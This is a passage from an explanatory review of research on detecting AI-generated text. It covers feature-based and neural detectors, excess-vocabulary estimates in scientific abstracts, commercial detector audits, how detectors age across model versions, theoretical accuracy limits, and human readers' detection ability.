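| Words in order, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting only, with the words blanked out | 73.1% |

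Most of the signal remains when word order and grammar are removed. Word order adds some, since shuffling the words raised the error rate from 4.9% to 11.1%. Letter frequencies add little, because all five models use letters in nearly the same proportions.

Sun and colleagues also built a classifier that a person can interpret. It counts every word and every pair of adjacent words in a response, gives less weight to those found in many responses, and adds up the weighted counts. It was right 85.5% of the time, against 95.1% for the network on text without punctuation or formatting, so it made about three times as many mistakes. Its weights show that "Certainly", "such as" and "overall" pointed to ChatGPT, while "according to" and "based on" pointed to Claude.

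Vocabulary is only part of the signal, however. After another model had reworded all the responses, a newly trained network still identified their source 91.4% of the time. Models must therefore also differ in what content they include and how much detail they give. These differences can be described too, though a word count would miss them.

One result counts against the probability view. Sun and colleagues generated text from a single Llama model using different sampling methods. A network used to tell two of the methods apart was right at most 59.6% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Ippolito and colleagues had found that the sampling method made a large difference to detection with GPT-2, an older model.

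The experiment included no human writing, though. It shows that each model uses certain words especially often, but a general detector of AI text needs features that are common in the output of many models but not in human writing.

### 284 features, 30 models and ten kinds of text

El Attar and colleagues looked for such shared features. They used human texts from ten sources, including restaurant reviews, news, stories and scientific writing, and had 30 models continue the first 30 words of each text. Their 284 measurements fall into eleven groups, including parts of speech, emotional vocabulary, named entities and readability. Their classifier multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds the results.

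They compared it with three other detectors trained on the same texts. Longformer is a fine-tuned neural network, FastText uses pairs of adjacent words, and the third uses GLTR's token ranks. The new material in the table is four more kinds of text, with AI versions written by GPT-4 and the much more recent GPT-5.6-sol.

| Detector | Macro-F1, familiar material | AUROC, familiar material | Macro-F1, new material | AUROC, new material |
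|---|---|---|---|---|
| 284 linguistic features | 0.832 | 0.969 | 0.811 | 0.883 |
| Longformer | 0.907 | 0.985 | 0.703 | 0.892 |
| FastText | 0.741 | 0.776 | 0.605 | 0.634 |
| GLTR | 0.458 | 0.729 | 0.498 | 0.624 |

Longformer, the opaque neural network, did better on familiar material. On new material the linguistic features scored much higher on macro-F1, but by AUROC the two detectors ranked the texts about equally well. The macro-F1 gap arose because Longformer's threshold was further from where it should have been. The linguistic features were therefore competitive with the neural network but not better. Their macro-F1 also varied widely around its average, from 0.98 or higher on news articles to below 0.5 on summaries of dialogues, which is no better than chance.

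Macro-F1 averaged only 0.602 across 70 tests in which both the kind of writing and the family of models were missing from the training data, with scores from 0.335 to 0.872. Part of the fall comes from the make-up of the tests. Each contained AI texts from only one family, so human texts were in the majority and false alarms lowered macro-F1 more. Average recall, the mean of the shares of human and AI texts labelled correctly, was 0.808, almost the same as the 0.812 on the new material in the table.

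El Attar and colleagues then removed one group of features at a time and retrained the classifier. Removing the three measures of lexical richness, or how varied and substantial a text's vocabulary is, lowered macro-F1 from 0.832 to 0.689 on familiar material and from 0.811 to 0.575 on new material. Removing any other group lowered it by at most 0.015, and removing some groups improved the results on new material. The three richness measures alone scored 0.894 on new material, better than all 284 features together. They were also the only group that helped with every kind of writing missing from the training data. Among classifiers trained and tested on a single model family, only those for OpenAI's and GLM's models did slightly better without the richness measures.

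### What lexical richness measures

This is the best result for the second view, but text length may distort one of the three measures, the type-token ratio. The ratio falls as a text gets longer, because writers start to repeat words. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, avoid the problem by averaging the ratio over windows of 50 words. El Attar and colleagues used the plain ratio, and in some of their examples the human text is far longer than the AI one. A football report of 978 tokens has a ratio of 0.28, while a Llama model's continuation of the same opening, at 160 tokens, has a ratio of 0.68. Most of that difference could come from length rather than from a richer vocabulary.

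Length is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the classifier did much worse without the richness measures even though the token count was still available. But the ratio does not fall in a straight line as texts get longer, so a classifier that only adds up weighted features may gain more from the ratio than from the token count. A test on texts of equal length would settle the question.

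The direction of the difference also varies between studies. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that people use a larger vocabulary of words and phrases than language models. In one group of creative texts in *Human vs. LLM Creativity* (2026), AI writing scored 191 and human writing 97 on a measure of diversity designed to depend less on length. A poorer vocabulary is therefore not a reliable sign of AI text, even if lexical richness is a useful feature for a classifier that has learned whether AI or human text is richer in a given collection.

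Another of the three measures is the number of words in a text that occur only once in the entire collection of texts. A teacher with a single essay could not calculate it, because it depends on thousands of other texts.

### Naming a feature and being able to count it

Many features of ordinary words and grammar have a name but show up only as a frequency over a large amount of text. The second view therefore doesn't imply that people could learn to see the patterns that detectors measure, though people often assume it does.

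The clearest example is *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 15.1 million abstracts published between 2010 and 2024. For each of 26,657 words, the study extended the trend from 2021 to 2022 to estimate the share of 2024 abstracts that would contain it, then compared this with the actual share. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. "Potential" was already common, so its ratio was modest, but the share of abstracts containing it was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected.

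If nothing else explains the excess, at least 5.2% of the abstracts must have gone through a language model. Kobak and colleagues raised this minimum by counting the abstracts that contained at least one word from a list. A list of ten common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "notably", gave an excess of 13.4 percentage points, and a separate list of 291 rarer words gave 13.6. They finally estimated that models had helped write at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024. Some of the excess could come from people who have picked up the models' vocabulary, though Kobak and colleagues expect this effect to be small.

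Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, improved the calculation. Let β be the share of papers that a model helped to write. The share of all papers containing a given word is then a mixture:

observed share = (1 − β) × human share + β × AI share

The AI share is unknown, but it cannot be more than 1, which gives a minimum for β:

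β ≥ (observed share − human share) / (1 − human share)

In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against an expected 33%. This implies that a model helped write at least 0.17/0.67, or about 25%, of abstracts. Using many words from the 2024 list, Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers from that month showed signs of a model's help.

So "these" is good evidence that models helped write at least a quarter of the abstracts, but it is almost useless for judging any one abstract. A reader who treated the word as a warning sign would suspect half of all authors. Kobak and colleagues say that their method cannot identify individual abstracts.

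Weak cues can be useful in large numbers, but a single word is unreliable in a short text, even if a model uses it ten times as often as people do. Suppose people use a certain word 3 times per 10,000 words and a model uses it 30 times. In a 300-word text, people would use it 0.09 times on average and the model 0.9 times. If the uses fall at random, the word appears at least once in 9% of human texts and 59% of AI texts. A reader relying on this word would miss 41% of the AI texts and wrongly flag 9% of the human ones.

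If a model used each of a hundred words 30 times per 10,000, a detector could identify its text at once, but those words would make up 30% of the text. More realistically, the model might use each word only twice as often as people do, 6 times per 10,000 instead of 3.

| Cue in a 300-word text | Average uses, human | Average uses, AI | Human texts flagged | AI texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
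| One word, 3 against 30 per 10,000; flag if it appears | 0.09 | 0.9 | 9% | 59% |
| One word, 3 against 6 per 10,000; flag if it appears | 0.09 | 0.18 | 9% | 16% |
| A hundred words, 3 against 6 per 10,000 each; flag at 14 or more uses in total | 9 | 18 | 7% | 86% |

A single word that the model uses twice as often as people do is almost useless for identifying AI text. A hundred such words together catch 86% of AI texts, with fewer false alarms than the single word. Detection would be somewhat worse in practice because real words cluster by topic and author.

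Like the type-token ratio, such a list is easy to describe but hard to apply by reading, because the reader would have to count how often each item appears in a text and know the human average. Sun and colleagues found that Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other four models, which a reader would probably not notice. A reader can notice "tapestry" in a sports report the first time it appears, because it looks out of place. A reader who knows about participial clauses can also spot each one, but people write them too, so only their frequency is evidence.

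### Were the features chosen after the fact?

Anyone who compares two large collections of text will find differences and can then name them. A sceptic might say that a list of "AI words" made this way describes one collection without explaining anything.

The objection has less force against grammar. Biber's features predate language models by decades, and Reinhart and colleagues tested their classifiers on passages not used in training. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026) applied similar features to student reports and reached similar conclusions. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues, 2025) used a quite different description of grammar and also found systematic differences between *New York Times* articles and imitations by six models. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*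 (2025) adds a control by measuring how far a model departs from human style relative to how much two consecutive passages of the same human text differ.

Word lists are more open to the objection, since researchers choose the words by looking at the data. Kobak and colleagues therefore ran the same search on earlier years. From 2013 to 2019, no word rose more than one percentage point above its expected share. During the pandemic, they found up to 190 excess words a year, almost all of them subject-matter words such as "respiratory". In 2024 they found 454, of which 379 were style words. They had sorted the words into these two categories without seeing which year each came from.

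Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, chose marker words using half of the journals and measured them in the other half. For years before ChatGPT, this procedure gave a false excess of at most 2.9 percentage points. For 2026, it gave an estimate that at least 33% of abstracts were written with a model's help. Holzwarth and colleagues' list passed a similar test over time. They fixed the list using data from 2024, and almost all of its words were still above their pre-ChatGPT levels in 2025.

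### How quickly named features go out of date

"Delve" is the best-known case of a cue that stopped working. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that its frequency in the abstracts of scientific preprints began to fall around April 2024, soon after researchers publicly identified such words as typical of ChatGPT. The frequency of "significant", which ChatGPT also overuses but which attracted less attention, kept rising. Geng and Trotta conclude that authors had started to remove the notorious words from their drafts. *Beyond Via* (2026) reports that newer models no longer favour "delve" or "intricate", and Lee found that the Korean words typical of models changed from one generation to the next.

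Naming a cue can therefore make it stop working sooner. A striking word is easy to describe and notice, so writers and developers can readily remove it. Geng and Trotta also observed a slight change in the frequency of "is" and "are". That change is of little use to a reader, but it is likely to last longer because nobody feels a need to avoid those words.

So far, few words have risen and then fallen in use as "delve" did. Bekkerman and colleagues tracked 14,484 words in 2.5 million scientific papers and found only 71 that had. Another 796 had surged since 2022, and 199, including "good" and "happen", had declined. But there are only three years of data since ChatGPT's release, and many of the 796 may yet fall too.

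A more serious problem is that a feature can still distinguish AI text from human text after the direction of the difference has reversed. Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2024), in *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, found that early open models used more pronouns and fewer nouns and adjectives than human journalists. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays written with newer models had half as many pronouns as essays people wrote themselves, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. News and essays are different genres, which may account for part of the reversal. Pronoun counts are still useful, but interpreting them requires knowing which models and which kind of writing are involved.

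Reinhart and colleagues ran into this limit when they tested their classifiers on abstracts of scientific preprints, some real and some written by the older GPT-3.5. Accuracy dropped sharply. The classifiers trained on text from post-trained models still did better than chance, but those trained on text from the original Llama models were right exactly half the time.

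## The view that detectors learn the habits of particular models and datasets

The third view holds that a trained detector learns what the AI and human texts in its training data look like, and can be very accurate on similar texts without finding anything common to all machine writing. Failures like that of Reinhart and colleagues' classifiers on GPT-3.5's abstracts support this view. A fair test needs a detector that works well, since a weak one can fail for many other reasons.

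### How developers build a trained detector

Pangram, a commercial detector from a New York company of the same name, is a well-documented example. Emi and Spero (2024) describe an early version in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*. They started with about 28 million human documents, all from 2021 or earlier to make it unlikely that chatbots had written any of them. More than half were reviews of products and businesses.

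Emi and Spero train their neural network on human texts, each paired with a "synthetic mirror", an AI text that matches it as closely as possible. Without this matching, the human and AI texts could differ in topic and length, and the network could separate them by either alone. For a review, the prompt gives the name of the business, the number of stars and the word count. For a student essay, they first ask a model for a suitable title, then for an essay of the same length with that title. Some prompts also include the opening sentences of the original, which pushes the model towards the human writer's style and makes the pair harder to tell apart. Emi and Spero remove introductions such as "Sure, here is an essay about", because the network would otherwise learn to look only for those.

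Adding more pairs soon stopped helping. Accuracy levelled off at about 40,000 examples for each kind of writing and stayed below 98% even with 100,000, probably because most texts were too easy to teach the network anything. Emi and Spero then concentrated on its mistakes:

1. They train the network on an initial set of human texts and mirrors.
2. They run it on the large pool of human documents and collect up to 10,000 texts of each kind that it wrongly labels as AI.
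3. They generate a mirror for each of these texts.
4. They add the new pairs to the training set, train again, and repeat the process for as long as the detector improves.

This reduced the false positive rate from 2.29% to 0.02% on human documents that Emi and Spero had kept out of training, and from 5.34% to 0.05% on Wikipedia articles. The rate also fell from 6.6% to below 1% on emails, a kind of writing they had left out of the training data. With the false positive rate set at 1%, the detector caught more than 99.6% of the texts from each of seven open models whose output was not in its training data.

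These last two results are evidence against the third view, at least in its simplest form. But the seven models were from much the same generation as those in the training data. One of them, Vicuna, was trained on conversations between ChatGPT and its users, so it unsurprisingly wrote like ChatGPT.

### What counts as AI text

Mirrors give the network clear examples of human and AI writing, but many real texts are a mixture. Pangram (2025) therefore introduced two intermediate categories, for light and moderate AI assistance, to distinguish people who use a model to smooth their own words from people who request a whole essay. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) gives the boundaries on a scale from 0 to 1. A text is classed as human if it scores up to 0.25, lightly assisted up to 0.5, moderately assisted up to 0.75, and AI above that.

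The boundary between human and AI text is partly a matter of choice. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, identify five definitions of AI text in earlier research and add two of their own. One common definition counts a document as AI text if the share of its tokens that came from a model reaches a threshold. A document with 40% AI tokens then counts as AI at a threshold of 30% but as human at 50%. Another definition counts a passage as human if its phrases occur in a reference collection of human writing, even if a model produced it. To compare the definitions, Dycke and colleagues collected more than 350 texts from 99 people and recorded every edit and request to a model. Detectors often did well by some definitions but not by others.

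The error rate also depends on whether a "mixed" label counts as AI. Isley and colleagues ran Pangram and a competitor, GPTZero, on admissions essays from before ChatGPT. Both detectors rarely labeled these essays "AI", but Pangram's false positive rate was much higher when "mixed" counted as AI too.

### Outside audits

In Pangram's own tests, Pangram 4 caught 99.66% of AI text and wrongly flagged 0.0041% of human writing, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake per 24,000 documents*. Error rates in outside tests have generally been somewhat higher, though still low.

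*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) is the most detailed study. Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including excerpts from novels, news articles, blogs, résumés, and reviews of products and restaurants. Four models current at the time (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a counterpart of similar length for every passage. Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors and a free one, a RoBERTa network fine-tuned on GPT-2's output. The table shows the error rates at a threshold of 0.5 on each detector's own scale. The ranges in the third column cover the four models, and those in the last column cover every combination of model and genre.

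| Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0.998–1.000 |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 0.960–1.000 |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% | 0.984–1.000 |
| RoBERTa, trained on GPT-2 | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% | 0.396–0.785 |

Jabarian and Imas rank Pangram first, mainly because it misses few AI texts and has almost no false positives, although GPTZero missed fewer texts from three of the four models. OriginalityAI's poor results come from its threshold rather than its ability to rank texts. It gave many AI novels low scores but human novels even lower ones, so the best threshold for novels was 0.0032. At that threshold, it missed 0.2% of Claude Opus 4's novel excerpts.

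The novels make the test easier than it looks. They supply half of the human passages and all date from before 2000, so a detector could partly rely on the difference between old and modern prose. By a standard formula for reading difficulty, the human excerpts require 45 years of schooling on average and the AI versions 8 to 10, because some of the old texts contain no full stops. A detector could sort those pairs correctly by punctuation alone. On the other genres, which are more informative, Pangram still wrongly flagged at most 0.75% of the human texts and missed at most 2% of any model's texts when each genre had its own threshold. Jabarian and Imas chose these thresholds on the same texts they used for testing, which inflates the results of all four detectors.

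The third view predicts RoBERTa's failure. The detector had learned GPT-2's habits, and in 2025 it labelled nearly everything as AI. On most of the news articles and résumés, it tended to score the human texts higher than the AI ones.

Newer versions of Pangram have also done well in outside tests. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), Pangram 4.1 wrongly flagged no human documents and caught 96.7% of the fully AI-written ones. Pangram is less reliable in other languages. Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram 4 caught 71% of the AI texts in a non-English collection, compared with 36% for the open detector they used on web pages.

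### Cues that belong to a dataset

A detector that scores well in an audit may only be recognising particular models, or even accidental properties of the way someone assembled the texts. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, using classifiers that rely on 30 linguistic measurements. They trained four kinds of classifier on each of two benchmarks: COLING, which is mostly informational text, and PAN, which consists of essays, news and fiction.

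The table gives the range of F1 scores for the four classifiers. These scores are for the AI class alone, so they do not count the human texts a detector labels correctly. The last row gives the score a program would get by labeling every text as AI, calculated from the number of human and AI texts in each test.

| Trained on | F1 on PAN | F1 on COLING |
|---|---|---|
| PAN | 95.5–97.3 | 67.2–76.6 |
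| COLING | 78.1–82.8 | 75.5–80.3 |
| Nothing: every text labelled AI | 78.4 | about 77 |

The PAN classifiers were excellent on PAN but no better on COLING than a program that always answers "AI". Pudasaini and colleagues suggest that COLING's variety may have made the classifiers trained on it more robust, because they scored as well on PAN as on COLING. Judging by the last row, however, the COLING classifiers may simply have learned little. In an analysis of 10,000 COLING texts, the best of them wrongly labeled 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts, or 74%, as AI.

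To find out which measurements the classifiers relied on, Pudasaini and colleagues used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features behind it. Suppose a detector gives the average text a score of 0.40 and one particular text 0.80. Knowing only that text's paragraph count would raise the score to 0.60, and knowing only how well it compresses would raise the score to 0.50. The paragraph count therefore adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so SHAP assigns it the average, 0.25. Compression gets 0.15, and the two add up to the full difference of 0.40.

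On PAN, the most important feature was the variety of parts of speech. On COLING, it was the number of paragraphs, followed by how well the text compresses. The human texts that the COLING classifier labelled correctly had a median of 17 paragraphs, while the AI texts it labelled correctly and the human texts it mislabelled as AI each had a median of one. Line breaks can depend on how a website or a researcher stored a text as well as on who wrote it, so paragraph count is a good example of a cue that is specific to a dataset.

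Some differences between AI and human text reverse from one dataset to another. The type-token ratio was higher for AI text than for human text on PAN (0.59 against 0.56) but lower on COLING (0.61 against 0.63). Modal verbs such as "might" were rarer in AI text on PAN but more common on COLING.

But the same study also found evidence of cues that carry over. On both benchmarks and on Ghostbuster, a third collection, AI texts were harder to read and had fewer grammatical mistakes, less variation in sentence length and a higher proportion of nouns and numbers. Combining the four PAN classifiers also raised the average F1 on Ghostbuster to 94.6, compared with 64.0 for the classifier that had been best on PAN. If the classifiers had learned only the peculiarities of PAN, combining them should not have helped so much. The results show that a detector may depend on accidental cues when better ones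 are available, and that a high score on one benchmark will not reveal this. Pudasaini and colleagues did not test neural networks, so their results apply to opaque detectors only by analogy.

### How detectors age

A stronger test keeps the kind of text the same and changes only the model. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, took 4,000 abstracts published in one scientific journal between 2009 and 2018. They had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba reduce each abstract to its key points and write a new abstract from those. They standardized quotation marks, dashes and other typography so that the detectors could not rely on them. They fine-tuned a neural network on different selections of these rewrites and set each detector's threshold to give 1% false positives.

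| Detector trained on | Tested on | Rewrites caught |
|---|---|---|
| The same version | Each of the 23 versions | 99.9% (median) |
| All earlier versions from the same company | 18 of the 20 later versions | 95.4% (median) |
| All earlier OpenAI versions | GPT-5 | 26.6% |
| All earlier Meta versions | Muse-Glimmer | 3.8% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 | GPT-4 | at most 0.2% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | Llama 3.3 | 99.5% |

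Detectors worked well on most new model versions but failed suddenly at two of them. The last row shows that a detector may work on another company's model from the same period, although it fails on later models from the company whose model it was trained on. The detector trained on GPT-4 flagged GPT-5.4's abstracts even less often than human ones.

Nakajima and Mizuno then compared the vocabularies of the versions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two collections use every word equally often and 1 when they have no words in common:

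JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

Here P and Q are the word frequencies of two versions, M is their average, and D(P‖M) is the sum over all words of P(w) log₂(P(w)/M(w)). The larger the divergence between two versions, the worse a detector trained on one did on the other, with a rank correlation of −0.85. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer were the versions that differed most from their closest predecessors. A detector that used only word frequencies failed at the same points. This suggests that the second and third views are compatible, since detectors may rely on ordinary words whose frequencies change with each generation of models, but it does not prove that vocabulary causes the failures.

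Training on more versions helps only up to a point. Combining all 23 detectors, so that a flag from any one was enough, caught nearly every rewrite but also flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts, because each detector added its own false positives. A single detector trained on a mixture of all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of the human abstracts but missed 34% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, although the mixture included examples from Muse-Glimmer.

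The commercial detector, Pangram 3.3.2, showed the same weakness. It wrongly flagged one human abstract in 5,000. It labelled only 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites as fully human, but 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. This version dates from May 2026, about three months before Muse-Glimmer's release, so its developers could not have trained it on Muse-Glimmer's text. Timing does not fully explain the misses, because the share Pangram missed across all 23 versions had no clear relation to release date. The rewrites also kept the content of human abstracts, which may have made them harder to detect than texts whose content also came from a model.

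Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, observed a similar gap soon after GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026. Pangram labelled only 34% of the model's abstracts as AI or AI-assisted, though it had been almost perfect on older models. At the time of this test, the company had reported catching 99.5% of GPT-5.4's texts. Ren and colleagues cannot fully explain why the two figures differ, but suggest that their prompts and shorter texts may have differed from Pangram's training data. The version of Pangram released in May did much better.

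They also tried a detector that adapts to the texts it has to judge. It compares labelled human texts with a new, unlabelled batch of human and AI writing to find the part of the batch that does not resemble the human texts. When the batch included text from a new model, this method did about as well as a detector trained on labelled examples from that model. So the new model's text was still recognisable, but the older detectors had learned different patterns.

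### Machine generation or post-training

If detectors learn models' habits, those habits might come from post-training or from generating text one token at a time, which all language models do. Reinhart and colleagues' comparison of Llama models with and without post-training suggests that post-training matters more, at least for grammar.

Tests of detectors provide similar evidence. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared how models continued the same human-written openings before and after post-training, with the length of the continuations controlled. Nearly all the detectors tested flagged the text written after post-training more often, and the difference was largest for the most accurate detectors. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report that GPTZero and Pangram often judged text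 from models without post-training to be overwhelmingly human. They conclude that current detectors mostly track the effects of post-training and the local context.

This fits how Emi and Spero built their training set. A mirror prompt is an instruction, such as a request for an 80-word, four-star review, and a model generally needs post-training to follow it reliably. A training set built from such mirrors would contain little AI text from models without post-training.

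Text from a model without post-training can still have a detectable signal. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) trained a detector on text from eight variants of a model, including the one without post-training. The detector, which measures how a text's predictability varies from token to token, was 97.3% accurate on that variant and reached 100% on some of the others. The experiment used only 600 texts, and the detector had been trained on other examples from every variant, but the result shows that generation itself can leave a pattern that a detector can learn if its training data include it. Commercial detectors seem to have learned mainly the stronger and more common pattern that post-training adds.

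### Which people the detector has seen

A detector also learns what human writing looks like, which varies between people and changes over time. Developers generally take their human examples from before 2022, because people may have had AI help with later texts. To estimate the effect of such changes, Ren and colleagues trained detectors as if language models had become widespread after 2010. A neural network correctly recognised 85.9% of human sentences from scientific abstracts in 2010, but only 73.4% in 2020. A widely used method based on word frequencies estimated that AI had written 2.3% of the sentences in 2010 and 15.1% in 2020, although the true figure was close to zero in both years. Estimates that allow for each word's earlier trend, like those of Kobak and colleagues, are less prone to this error.

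In the best-known example of such errors, Liang and colleagues tested early commercial detectors in 2023 on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English test. The detectors wrongly flagged 48–76% of the essays as AI-written. A likely reason is that learners often use simple, common words, which lowers the perplexity of their writing.

Later detectors do much better on these essays. According to Emi and Spero, an updated version of GPTZero wrongly flagged 7.7% of them, or 1.1% not counting those it labeled "possible AI content", and Pangram flagged none. With only 91 essays, flagging none is compatible with a true error rate of about 3%. But Pangram also flagged none of 3,907 essays by learners in American schools and only 0.09% of 5,600 essays by students at Asian universities.

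These are the company's own figures, and they reflect its choice of training data, which included 165,000 documents by non-native writers. Pangram 3.3 again made no mistakes on the 91 essays, but Masrour and colleagues warn against relying on published benchmarks because developers can easily train on them. The early bias is therefore no longer typical of the best detectors on standard English essays, though it may persist for groups poorly represented in the training data.

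### A limit on every detector

Whatever a detector has learned, the overlap between human and AI text limits its AUROC as well as its average error. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV), which is 1 minus the overlap. TV ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. It is also the largest difference any rule could achieve between the share of AI texts it flags and the share of human texts it flags.

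The share of AI texts that a detector catches can therefore exceed its false positive rate by at most TV:

share of AI texts caught ≤ false positive rate + TV

The share caught cannot be more than 1 either. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the share caught against the false positive rate. If a detector reached the limit at every point, the curve would start at TV, rise in a straight line until it reached 1, and stay there. Adding up the area underneath gives the bound that Sadasivan and colleagues published in 2023:

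AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.2, the highest possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. With a TV of 0.9, it is 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.405 = 0.995. The highest possible average accuracy on the two classes, which Ren and colleagues write as (1 + TV)/2, is 60% in the first case and 95% in the second. The highest possible detection rate at a 1% false positive rate differs more, at 21% and 91%.

Sadasivan and colleagues argued that as models get better at imitating people, the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text will shrink, and even the best detector will get closer to random guessing. Chakraborty and colleagues replied that TV grows with the amount of text. As long as the two distributions are not identical, a detector can separate them as reliably as one likes, given enough independent samples from the same source.

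Suppose a property appears in 60% of AI sentences and 40% of human ones, so that a detector that sees only this property has a total variation distance (TV) of 0.2 to work with. If the detector judges from one sentence, it is wrong 40% of the time. If it has 25 independent sentences and follows the majority, it is wrong about 15% of the time. If it has 100 and flags texts in which more than 50 have the property, it wrongly flags 1.7% of human texts and misses 2.7% of AI texts.

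Sentences in a real essay, like its words, are not independent of one another, so 100 of them provide less evidence than this calculation assumes. Using several texts helps only if the same person or model wrote all of them, and sometimes the only text available is a short answer or a product review.

For the models tested so far, TV seems to be high. When Ren and colleagues trained and tested detectors on the same model, average accuracy on the two classes was almost always above 89%, even for single sentences from scientific abstracts. By their formula, this requires a TV of at least 0.78. Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors typically caught 99.9% of whole abstracts with 1% false positives, which requires a TV of at least 0.989. The mathematical limit therefore cannot explain why detectors failed on GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer. Human and AI abstracts were still almost completely separable, but only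 a detector trained on the new model's text could separate them.

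## Whether readers can detect AI text and say how

When a new model comes out, developers can retrain a detector on labelled examples of its text. Most readers get no such training, because they see plenty of AI text but seldom find out whether they guessed right. Experiments on readers need to test whether they can identify AI text separately from whether they can explain how they identified it. The chicken sexers could sort chicks correctly but couldn't explain how. Many readers of AI text can do neither, although they give their reasons with confidence.

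### Untrained readers

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023) reports six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether short self-descriptions, of the kind found on job, dating and home-rental sites, were written by real users or by language models customised for the task. In the three main experiments, participants were right only 50–52% of the time. Offering money for correct answers did not help (51.6%), and neither did telling participants after each answer whether they were right (51.2%).

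Different readers agreed about the same profile slightly more often than chance, so they must have shared some cues, but those cues had little to do with whether a person or an AI wrote it. When asked to explain a judgment, readers most often mentioned content, such as family and life experiences (40% of responses), followed by grammar (28%) and tone (24%).

People can be wrong about their own reasons, so Jakesch and colleagues also measured features of the profiles and compared them with the readers' verdicts and each profile's true source. Readers were right to treat nonsensical or repetitive content as a sign of AI. They also treated grammatical errors, long words and unusual word pairs as signs of AI, though all three were more common in human profiles. They took first-person pronouns and talk of family as signs of a human writer, but neither was significantly more common in human profiles.

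A separate group of 1,300 people marked whether profiles were nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical, without having to say who wrote them. A simple rule labelled a profile as AI if at least one in three of these readers called it nonsensical or repetitive, and it was right 58.8% of the time. The rule pools the answers of two or three people, which may explain part of its advantage. Still, the result suggests that readers could notice some useful cues but let misleading ones override them. The rule is also a very small detector whose features are people's answers to questions.

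*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) concludes from 2,318 judgments of news texts that people cannot reliably detect AI writing. Participants placed each text on a scale from "certainly machine" to "certainly human", and the average scores for the two kinds of text did not differ significantly. This is weak evidence, because about 98% of the texts came from language models. If the judgments were spread evenly across the texts, only about 46 concerned human writing, too few to distinguish guessing from an AUROC of 0.58. The reported numbers are also inconsistent, because 1,054 people who each judged at least five texts would have made more than 5,000 judgments.

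A more balanced study did find a modest ability to detect AI text. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, had 214 people judge 500 texts in ten genres, half of them written by language models. After poor-quality responses were removed, participants were about 59% accurate, compared with 88% for two automatic detectors. Participants could justify a verdict by choosing descriptors from a list. They tended to link monotony and a lack of coherence with AI, but choosing descriptors had very little effect on their accuracy. Since the descriptors were optional, the people who used them may have differed from those who did not, or they may have used them mainly on harder texts.

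In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of roughly 100-word passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. Without feedback, the readers picked the human passage 55.4% of the time, and they did worse than chance when they were most confident.

### Skilled readers

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, looked for people who could detect AI text much better. They took nonfiction articles, mostly under 1,000 words, from American newspapers and magazines, and had a language model write a counterpart to each from its title and subtitle. Readers saw one article at a time, without its title, judged whether a person or a model wrote it, and explained why.

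Five people judged the first 60 articles. Four of them either did not use language models or did not use them for writing. On average, these four caught 56.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones as AI, yet they rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5. The fifth, a freelance editor who used language models every day, made only two mistakes.

Russell and colleagues then tested ten more people who had edited AI text and worked as writers or editors. Five passed a short test of difficult articles, and four of those five then judged at least 90% of the 60 articles correctly. Those four and the first editor formed a panel of five experts, who judged another 240 articles without feedback.

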